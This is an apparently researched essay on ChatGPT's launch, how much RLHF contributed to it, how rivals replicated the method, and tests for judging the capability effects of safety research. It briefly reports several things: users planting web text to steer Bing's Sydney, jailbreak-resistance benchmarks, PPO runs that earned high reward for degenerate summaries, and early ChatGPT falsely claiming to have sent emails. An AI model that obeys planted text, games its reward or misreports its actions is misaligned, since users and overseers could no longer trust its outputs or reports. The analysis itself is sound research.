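In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called this the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. Some customers had been trying earlier versions for more than a year. According to the announcement, the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with carefully worded prompts.

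The press reported InstructGPT as a modest improvement, largely in safety. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might offer theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random webpage. InstructGPT gave an answer a child could follow. Axios added that the new model was slightly less toxic but no less biased. The trade press emphasized toxicity in headlines such as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, which presented InstructGPT as a safety improvement.

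On 28 November, OpenAI released a new model for developers, text-davinci-003. ChatGPT followed two days later and had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and said they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* points out that the mobile game Pokémon GO grew faster, though it had months of publicity first. AI Impacts found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

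The early user numbers are uncertain. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) gives "more than 30 million users" after two months, less than a third of the UBS estimate. The Verge reported 300 million weekly users by December 2024. *오픈AI 브록먼, "늘어나는 감시" 대비 주문…주간 이용자 12억 명보다 미래 매출 택했다* (송태섭, 2026), a Korean news report about a memo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives 1.2 billion by December 2026. Brockman told staff in the memo to judge the business by revenue and not by the number of users, so even a perfect forecast of users would not have shown how much ChatGPT was worth.

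### What the staff expected

The team had good reasons to expect little from ChatGPT. Its members thought of chatbots as a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedents. OpenAI had shown one at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and got almost no reaction, and Facebook had just taken down Galactica, a model that produced false research. About 50 friends and family members tried the ChatGPT prototype. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told The Verge that roughly 10% of them used it every day. Two company founders in the group talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this daily use as a sign of lasting appeal, but at the time, about five daily users out of 50 could just as well have indicated a niche product.

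In a Slack poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When somebody suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. A passage from The Atlantic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts give different top guesses, unless they describe separate polls. In its first five days, ChatGPT gained at least ten times as many users as the highest bet in the pool, and 20 to 100 times as many as most employees guessed on Slack.

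In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in *MIT Technology Review* that March, four of the people who built ChatGPT described their surprise at its popularity. John Schulman had expected the chatbot to gain a following but not to become mainstream. Fedus knew that earlier general-purpose chatbots had failed, though the private test had given the team some confidence that people might enjoy this one. Leike said they did not understand what was making it spread. Brockman told *Forbes* in February 2023, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Of these published opinions, only that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dates from launch day. He called ChatGPT an early demo and correctly predicted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal, i think", but he gave no number.

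The rest are recollections, and people may understate their earlier expectations after a great success. But the company's behaviour is consistent with them. Managers told staff not to describe the release as a product launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours. Nick Turley, the head of product, told The Verge that he would never have shipped it just before a holiday had he known. If the company had expected millions of users, it would probably have bought more capacity and picked another week.

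The trial over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI abandoned its nonprofit mission adds a little evidence about what managers expected. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Perhaps managers thought the release was too small to report. But Toner offered the failure to tell the board as an example of a wider pattern of secrecy, and if she is right, the board's ignorance is not evidence of what managers expected.

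### Four ingredients

ChatGPT combined a base model from the GPT-3.5 family, which was stronger than the original GPT-3, with supervised training on dialogue, RLHF, and a free web page where anyone could type a question. People wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of the training dialogues, with suggestions from a model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* also reports that OpenAI recorded trainers' conversations with the chatbot to build the reward model, so both supervised training and RLHF used dialogue data.

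It is unclear from the team's comments which ingredient mattered most. Fedus said that the conversational data turned out to have "a big positive impact". Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors, but that ChatGPT was easier to use and quicker to infer what people meant. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, credited the training on human preferences with teaching the model to refuse many bad requests. That training also produced the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which nobody had written in on purpose but which raters liked.

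OpenAI's models for developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, also had some of the same ingredients. So did the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became known as Sydney.

| Ingredient | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | A newer OpenAI model |
| Supervised training | General examples | General examples | Dialogue | Dialogue, outsiders guess |
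| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No, outsiders guess |
| Free chat interface | No | No | Yes | Yes, in a search engine |

Credit for ChatGPT's success is hard to divide among the four ingredients because they probably multiplied one another's effects. If each had doubled the audience, removing any one would have halved it. Half the audience would then have depended on RLHF, but half would also have depended on the web page, and the four shares would add up to 200%. For a joint research project, the useful question is what would have happened if OpenAI had built the same product with the next-best training method.

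### Christiano against Habryka

In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano answered that little would have changed. He thought ChatGPT spread because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that didn't know how good language models had become, or even how good GPT-3 had been in 2020. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect, and that people would have learned what the models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released if not before. Another participant agreed, and guessed that a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts would have excited a journalist or an investor about as much.

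Oliver Habryka thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which he estimated at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He first argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, but Christiano pointed out that the base model had also improved a good deal. Habryka's better argument was about offensive outputs, which had embarrassed the makers of earlier chatbots. He thought it would have been far more painful to prevent them by writing examples than by rating outputs. Christiano replied that the main problem with the earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were much weaker.

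The quiet year before the launch is weaker evidence for Christiano than it looks. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year, and the public had paid no attention. But for most of that year developers had text-davinci-002, which was trained without RLHF. They got the RLHF version on 28 November and the public got the chat page on 30 November, so the timing can't show how much each change contributed to the public's response.

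One participant tried to reconcile the two positions by guessing that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that a company decides whether to release a chatbot largely on its bad answers. Someone else replied that this depends on the customer, because a person who asks for five drafts and keeps the best does not much mind if the worst is terrible.

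### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

These two models come closest to a controlled comparison, but for most of 2022 many outsiders wrongly assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, since OpenAI presented its developer models as InstructGPT and the InstructGPT paper described RLHF. A footnote in OpenAI's January announcement said that the models on sale used a slightly different training method, but the company published the details only around the time of ChatGPT. It had trained text-davinci-002 on written examples and on model outputs that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7, and had then trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a correction to an earlier post about text-davinci-002's quirks, concedes that its author had promoted "an attractive hypothesis to the status of decisive fact". So in mid-2022 even an attentive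 outsider could not have been certain whether the best-known product of human-feedback research used RLHF.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002 soon after the newer model came out. Scale AI supplied human feedback to OpenAI, so it had an interest in the result, but it published unflattering numbers too. It tested both models on classifying 250 restaurant-site reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of eleven reviews that could be chance. With no examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 and about as well as the older model did with examples. It was also much better at rhyme and metre. Its summaries of 60 articles were about 65% longer than the older model's, and when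 the prompt asked for a single sentence, they averaged 42 words, compared with 23.

The result without examples is the most relevant to ChatGPT, because developers know to put worked examples in a prompt, but members of the public usually just type a question. If RLHF's main effect was to make the examples unnecessary, developers who already wrote careful prompts would have seen only a modest improvement, while untrained users would have seen a large one. Anthropic's large models had shown a similar pattern in April 2022, when human feedback helped on tests without examples and made little difference on tests with them. This makes explanations based on the interface alone less convincing, because an open chat page is only attractive if the model behind it can handle carelessly written questions. However, supervised training on dialogue might have taught the same skill, and neither model in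 Scale AI's test had that training.

Christiano took comparisons like this one as evidence that RLHF had a real but modest effect. This evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different method. Text-davinci-002 was also a product of human ratings, because it learned to imitate outputs that people had chosen. Some participants in the discussion counted its training as a simple form of reinforcement learning. One suggested that some of those top-rated outputs might have come from an earlier RLHF model, in which case text-davinci-002 had learned indirectly from RLHF. The comparison therefore measures what a reward model and reinforcement learning add to simpler uses of human judgement, and probably understates the total effect of human feedback.

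### Sydney

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, seemed to supply the missing experiment because it was a strong model with a chat interface and, apparently, no RLHF. It soon became notorious for hostile replies. OpenAI said only that Bing ran on one of its next-generation models, which Microsoft had customised for search. The pseudonymous writer Gwern inferred from the chatbot's behaviour that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts instead of RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Sydney had received a few months of the best available alternative to RLHF and was still "economically unviable", while ChatGPT had survived months of attempts by internet trolls to make it misbehave.

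The comparison has more confounders than the one between OpenAI's two models. Sydney's base model was different, and Microsoft may have trained it badly. One participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Sydney also read web pages while it answered, and users planted text on the web to steer it. ChatGPT was not exposed to this attack at launch because it did not search the web. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but doubted it, and offered to bet that more supervised training without RLHF would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

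Sydney does support the narrower point that a small gain in average accuracy can go with a large difference in how safely a company can put its name on a chatbot. Tests like Scale AI's measure average performance on ordinary tasks, and a public chatbot also has to withstand people who are trying to make it fail. That resistance is a safety property, and Sydney's reception made clear that it is also a commercial requirement. But Sydney's training is known only by guesswork, so nobody can say how much of the resistance RLHF supplied.

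### How wrong the forecasts were

Anyone who read Ouyang and colleagues in March 2022 could have predicted the direction. Paid raters who compared replies to requests from OpenAI's customers preferred models trained this way, and the company had already made closely related models its default. ChatGPT's success confirmed that forecast but added little evidence, because the launch, unlike the paper's tests, was not a controlled comparison. The launch also doesn't show that RLHF was the right technique to bet on. All four ingredients reached the public together, and OpenAI never released a version with supervised dialogue training alone alongside ChatGPT, which would have tested Christiano's claim.

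Most of the people closest to the product underestimated its first-week audience by a factor of 20 or more, even though they had the model, its test scores, a year of experience with paying developers, and fifty trial users. As with the InstructGPT experiments, none of this information measured interest among people who had never used a language model.

The guesses may have been reasonable. If a chatbot like this had a one in fifty chance of reaching a million users in a week, then 50,000 was a sensible guess, and we cannot tell from one launch whether the staff misjudged the odds or got an unlikely result. That would take a record of many guesses about many launches. The episode does show that an honest internal estimate can be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, so a low estimate in a company's files is weak evidence that a project had little commercial value.

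The launch date depended partly on how OpenAI settled an internal disagreement. Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, and others wanted to build a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for releasing a general chatbot early, and in mid-November he made the final decision to launch on the 30th. Customers had first used an InstructGPT model in January 2021, so 22 months passed between the first commercial use of this research and the public noticing it. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, the public would have noticed about three and a half months later. To forecast the date, an outsider would have had to predict the outcome of an argument that OpenAI's own staff settled only two weeks before the launch.

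## Replications: whether the value lay in the idea or in the know-how

OpenAI's competitors could read the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The best evidence of how much know-how they needed beyond what the paper contained comes from researchers who later tried to reproduce the method or get the same result with fewer resources.

### Twenty-five details

Outsiders had the most trouble with the reinforcement learning. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and others published in 2017. PPO changes a model in small steps. It divides a reply's probability under the new version of the model by its probability under the old one, and gives no credit for further change once this ratio leaves a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The developer has to run up to four models together: the one in training, the starting model,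 the reward model, and a fourth that estimates how well an unfinished reply will score.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation system from scratch. They had unusual advantages, because OpenAI had released its human comparisons and some of its code, and summaries are much easier to judge than open-ended answers. They still listed 25 details that a team has to settle. For example, many developers use one marker both for the end of a text and for the blank padding after it. The software ignores padding during training, so the model never learns to stop writing. A formula in OpenAI's paper also contained a small mistake and didn't match the released code. Elsewhere the researchers had to make "an educated guess", such as how OpenAI had got a million training episodes out of 116,722 posts.

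Three and a half years after OpenAI's original work, Huang and colleagues published the first open reproduction of how its results improved with model size. They trained models with about 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each from different random starting points. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their best model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Two runs at the smallest size earned high rewards for summaries that ran words together without spaces, but GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

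In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University and ByteDance used plain PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter chat assistant. The reward score kept rising, but people and GPT-4 did not find the answers better. The researchers then tested the known stabilising tricks one at a time and found that the penalty for drifting from the starting model was critical. Anthropic had reported that this penalty, which it set very low, made no significant difference to its own training. That may well have been true of its much larger models, but a small laboratory that followed its example could have dropped the part it most needed.

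They also found that a reward model trained for only 200 steps was about as accurate as a fully trained one, but gave poor results when they used it for reinforcement learning. Papers usually report accuracy, so a reader could have matched the published number and still failed at the reinforcement learning.

With the tricks in place, human raters preferred the English model to its supervised-only version 62% of the time on harmlessness and preferred the supervised-only version 5% of the time. On helpfulness, the split was 44% to 30%. The rest were ties. GPT-4 also compared the models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, and ChatGPT's share of wins fell from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. Eight months after ChatGPT's launch, a capable team relying mostly on published work had narrowed the safety gap but not closed it. Zheng and colleagues did not report the gap on helpfulness,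 which customers would probably have noticed more.

### A million comparisons

Rivals lacked more than code. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta wrote that several freely available models already matched GPT-3 as raw text predictors, but that none was a suitable substitute for ChatGPT, Bard or Claude. They attributed the gap to fine-tuning, which can require a lot of computing and human labour and is "often not transparent or easily reproducible". Their own chat model took several months of work and over a million human comparisons, which arrived in 14 weekly batches. Stiennon and colleagues had used about 65,000 comparisons in 2020, and Anthropic about 162,000 in 2022.

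Meta bought the comparisons in batches because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those it was trained on. As the assistant improves, its replies change and the old comparisons become less useful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the same approach for the next generation, with six rounds that each used new comparisons between replies from two different models. Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the reply they chose, on a four-level scale.

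A company can hire people to make these judgements, including through specialist firms such as Scale AI. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that freelancing sites such as Upwork give an idea of the typical rater (Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*). OpenAI's raters for English writing were mostly in the United States, while those for science and mathematics were more often in India and other poorer countries. Schulman thought some of them were at least as good at the task as OpenAI's researchers, and more careful.

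Knowing what to ask labellers to do is harder to buy. OpenAI's earlier models were meant to complete text helpfully, and Schulman said this confused both the models and the labellers. With chat, people already had an intuition for how a helpful robot should behave, so their judgements were more consistent. That lesson is easy to write down now, but OpenAI learned it by running the labelling.

Schulman called this kind of training "something of a moat", because it takes many skilled people and a lot of unwritten knowledge. He agreed with Patel that it accounted for most of the roughly 100 points that GPT-4's rating had gained since its release. On this chess-style scale, a model rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. Schulman led the team that did the work, so he may overrate its difficulty, but the gain is large for a model that OpenAI had already finished pre-training.

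### A thousand examples

Two months before the Llama 2 paper, another group, mostly at Meta, published a result that seems to contradict it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 example answers, without human comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or selected the rest themselves. They hypothesized that a model learns almost everything in pre-training and that later training mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

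Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test questions with those of other assistants:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer as good or better | Other assistant's answer better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |

The middle column includes ties, so it makes LIMA look better than it was. Even so, LIMA cost almost nothing to fine-tune and did better than OpenAI's RLHF model from five months earlier. The base models were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, but it does support Paul Christiano's argument that supervised training on good dialogues would have produced nearly the same ChatGPT.

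The result depended heavily on which examples the researchers picked. When they trained a smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT rated its replies half a point higher on a six-point scale than when they used 2,000 unfiltered answers. A model of LIMA's size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples did worse than LIMA. Adding 30 handmade conversations to the training data made LIMA much better at keeping a conversation going. Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT at OpenAI claimed to have sent emails, and that about 30 examples mostly fixed this.

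LIMA replaced a large labelling operation with a few researchers' judgement about what a good answer looks like, so it did not show that know-how was unnecessary. They made their choices in 2023, when researchers in the field had been using ChatGPT for months. Zhou and colleagues called the work laborious and noted that the products they compared LIMA with might have been trained on millions of real requests.

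LIMA was also not safe enough for a company to release as a public chatbot. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive questions, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. This fits the suggestion that RLHF matters more for preventing bad answers than for improving good ones, though ten questions are very few. Meta itself later released a model trained on a million comparisons, and two of the LIMA researchers, Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao, worked on it.

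### Preferences without reinforcement learning

The same month, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed at Stanford that developers could keep the human comparisons and drop most of the machinery. They took the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had given for the best possible model under the drift penalty, and solved it for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)] + a constant

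Here ρ is the starting model's probability for the reply *y* and π is the trained model's. The constant is the same for every reply to the same message, so it cancels in the preference formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The probability that a rater prefers A to B then depends only on how far training has raised or lowered each reply's probability. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model, and the developer can train it directly to predict the raters' choices, without generating new replies or running PPO.

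With β at 0.1, direct preference optimisation (DPO) would in theory raise the odds of kettle draft A over draft B by the same factor as RLHF, nearly 3,000, but more directly.

DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But when Huang and colleagues trained DPO and a separate reward model on the same summary data, DPO predicted the raters' choices less accurately at all three model sizes. One reason they suspected was that a reward model can express a big difference in quality by changing one number, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many words.

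Developers took up DPO quickly anyway, and Huang and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu and Mixtral among the models that used it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still counts PPO as an important baseline in open systems, despite the computing it needs. But anyone who thought in March 2022 that skill with PPO would protect OpenAI's lead would have seen much of that protection disappear within 14 months.

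DPO still needs human or AI comparisons, and the choice of comparisons matters. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often a model's ten answers to the same question were all essentially alike. This happened on 4.0% of questions for Zephyr, whose developers ran DPO on a single dataset, and on 0.5% for a Tülu model trained on a more varied and carefully balanced collection. The Tülu model had also gone through a later stage of reinforcement learning, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

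### How much of the delay was skill

People often judge the value of know-how by how long rivals took to catch up. Bard and Claude were available by April 2023, when Zhou and colleagues tested them, about 13 months after the InstructGPT paper. Meta released its chat version of Llama 2 in July, 16 months after the paper. The simplest reading is that OpenAI had a lead of more than a year, and that publishing the paper did little to shorten it.

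But a company with the know-how still won't build a chatbot if it doesn't want one. No rival offered the general public anything comparable in the eight months between the paper and ChatGPT, and two major competitors appeared within five months of the launch. Competitors learned from the launch that customers existed, but they learned little about training. Anthropic and Google's sister company DeepMind already had RLHF systems, so most of their delay must have come from priorities, caution or doubt about demand.

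Meta is a better test of know-how, because it had not published an RLHF assistant. If the "several months" it spent on fine-tuning means four to eight, then at least half of the 16-month lag was spent on something else. Treating the whole lag as the value of OpenAI's know-how would then overstate that value by a factor of two or more.

OpenAI itself was slow for reasons unrelated to skill. Lenny Bogdonoff, a former employee, recalls that ChatGPT grew out of the chat interface of an earlier research project, WebGPT, but that most staff did not see the interface's significance at the time (New Savanna's *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026)). Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 that August. The first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were so exciting that people forgot about chat for a while.

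Patel also asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman said, but an outsider could have come "decently close" if GPT-3.5 had been available there. One round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough; people would have had to correct the model's own answers and retrain it several times.

Schulman has since gone further, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, an unofficial summary of an interview. He reportedly thinks that with full hindsight a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. That would mean the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, not money. But full hindsight includes knowing which of many plausible ideas would work and how to run them, which is the most valuable kind of know-how. His estimate assumes a perfectly informed team, which did not exist in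 2018.

### Recipes anyone can run

By 2025, much of what Huang and colleagues had to rediscover was available as working software. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, publishes its models with their training data and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training by supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and reports gains at each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) puts the data used for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 2.3 million worked solutions, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement learning problems.

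Outsiders can now repeat such training almost mechanically. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used Ai2's published commands for an earlier 1-billion-parameter model unchanged, with 866,138 fine-tuning examples and 378,301 preference pairs. Using the recipe on another family of models required changing only a marker at the start of each text and the maximum length.

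These recipes rely partly on outputs from competitors' models. The 2.3 million worked solutions came from two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. An audit, *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), found that the preference data for Ai2's Tülu 3 includes outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and several other developers. Schulman had expected this. He told Patel that smaller companies could copy a rival's outputs, or use its model as a judge, and catch up "to a large extent", although larger companies mostly refrained because the terms of service forbid it. He also suspected that some hired raters were pasting their tasks into chatbots. Competitors can therefore get some of a company's know-how from its product, even without an agreement to share it.

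### What a joint project would hand over

A joint project could share its results, code, labelled data or people, and each would have helped a rival by a different amount. A rival could learn from published results that human feedback worked. But Zheng and colleagues still had training runs collapse, and the published results left out details that Huang and colleagues could settle only from the code. Shared code saves a competent team that trial and error, which probably takes weeks or months, but the code loses its value once somebody publishes a good free version.

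Labelled data can transfer a great deal even between organisations with no contact. Zheng and colleagues' English model learned its preferences from about 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic had published, most of them about helpfulness. Pooled data becomes less useful as models improve, and also when it is poorly documented. Huang and colleagues found that their smallest reward model agreed with the raters 77% of the time on one batch of OpenAI's comparisons but 51% of the time, about chance, on another. They also found that OpenAI had documented the batches only sparsely.

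Lending staff probably transfers the most know-how, though the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic and DeepMind both had full RLHF systems before ChatGPT, and both employed people who had done the original work. An engineer on loan learns which experiments failed, how to brief raters and which published numbers to ignore, then takes that knowledge back to their employer.

A forecast that human feedback will improve products would have been the same whether a project published a paper or lent each member two experienced engineers for six months. In 2021 the loan might have saved a competitor much of the several months that Meta later spent. RLHF code that few outsiders could have written in 2021 is now free to download from Ai2. A lawyer reviewing such a project therefore needs a separate forecast for each thing the members will share, made for the date they will share it.

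## Tests proposed for judging capability effects in advance

Since 2020, AI safety researchers have proposed several methods for judging capability effects in advance, mostly to help one another avoid speeding up AI by accident. A lawyer reviewing a joint project could use any of them to forecast what shared code, data or staff will be worth. The quickest is a score out of ten, and the most elaborate is a statistical comparison of dozens of finished models. None had been published when OpenAI and DeepMind began their work on human feedback, so testing them on RLHF means working out what a careful user would have concluded from the evidence available at the time.

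### Critch's neglect scores

Late in 2020, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who studies how AI could lead to human extinction, rated ten research areas. He scored each out of ten for how much further work on it would help prevent extinction, and for how neglected it had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective", but anyone can apply the reasoning behind the 2030 scores to another area by asking who besides safety researchers will want the results and whether they will pay for them. If large companies will pay, the area won't stay neglected, and safety research in it will probably also help those companies sell products.

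Critch gave preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, 1/10 for helpfulness. He rated its neglect at 5/10 in 2015, 1/10 in 2020 and 0/10 in 2030. He thought it would most likely be used to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click. The advertising industry had always depended on preference learning. If another training method replaced reinforcement learning, preference learning for that method would soon follow. He also thought that progress on alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

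He apologised to anyone he had offended, since many of his readers worked on alignment. He compared his worry to one he had felt in 2011, when a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng led him to believe that deep learning would take off. He now expected preference learning and alignment to take off "in the 2020's and 2030's".

This is the clearest dated warning about which technique to watch. Critch wrote it more than a year before the InstructGPT paper, but after Stiennon and colleagues published their results on summaries. He did not estimate how much preference learning would be worth, and his date range spanned two decades.

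A commenter in the same discussion also scored the ten areas, admittedly on the spot and from intuition, and gave preference learning 8/10 for safety value, where Critch had given it 1/10. Their neglect scores were only a point apart. They agreed that other people would want the technique but disagreed almost completely about how much good it would do.

### Two measurements and a questionnaire

In June 2022, three months after the InstructGPT paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers show they are improving the balance between safety and general capability. A researcher would measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes a proxy for general ability, such as Atari scores or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A method that raises both may only be making the model smarter, which can help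 or harm safety. Under the more cautious version of the rule, a method should leave general capability roughly unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary image models get better at it as they become more accurate, so a researcher can report "safety progress" just by building a more accurate model. Some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended research on these methods.

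They also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers, in which no single answer is decisive. The questions include whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study, and whether the ability in question correlates with general cognitive ability or education in people. Another is whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". Researchers must also describe one way their work could speed up AI.

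Hendrycks and Mazeika applied this thinking to human feedback, which search, advertising and translation companies had long used. They wrote that because users prefer smarter models, training on user preferences "can amount to making models more generally intelligent". They suggested that researchers teach models lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They also distrusted truthfulness as a goal, since being truthful partly means being accurate, and recommended calibration (knowing how sure to be) and honesty instead.

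### The Safetywashing calculation

Two years later, Hendrycks helped test this sort of reasoning against data in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with a table of results for 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the 12 tests that spread the models out the most. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score. These scores accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table.

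Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which Ren and colleagues would write as 80%. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called anything below 40% low.

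| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Human preference | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Overseeing models that know more than people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethical behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
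| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

A higher score means a safer model on every row, so negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. Around half the benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. The result could also depend on the formula used. One measure of calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation because it partly measures accuracy.

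Ren and colleagues concluded that "intuitive arguments are a poor predictor of empirical correlations" and that it is hard to tell in advance which benchmarks will be independent of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika did better in their 2022 guide than this suggests. They had expected preferences and truthfulness to be closely tied to capability, and both were. Calibration was tied to capability on some measures but not others. Results for human values were also mixed, since knowledge of ethics rose with capability but ethical behaviour did not.

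The method is seriously limited for judging a joint project because it tests benchmarks, not techniques. A high correlation shows that smarter models score better on a safety benchmark, but not that a new technique that raises the score will make a model smarter or easier to sell.

Later studies have also found these correlations unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents. One, R-Judge, requires a model to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what an agent did. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. Two of the safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across eighteen. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from those eighteen, the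 correlation was 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Anyone who calculated such correlations in 2022, when few chat models existed, could easily have found a spurious one.

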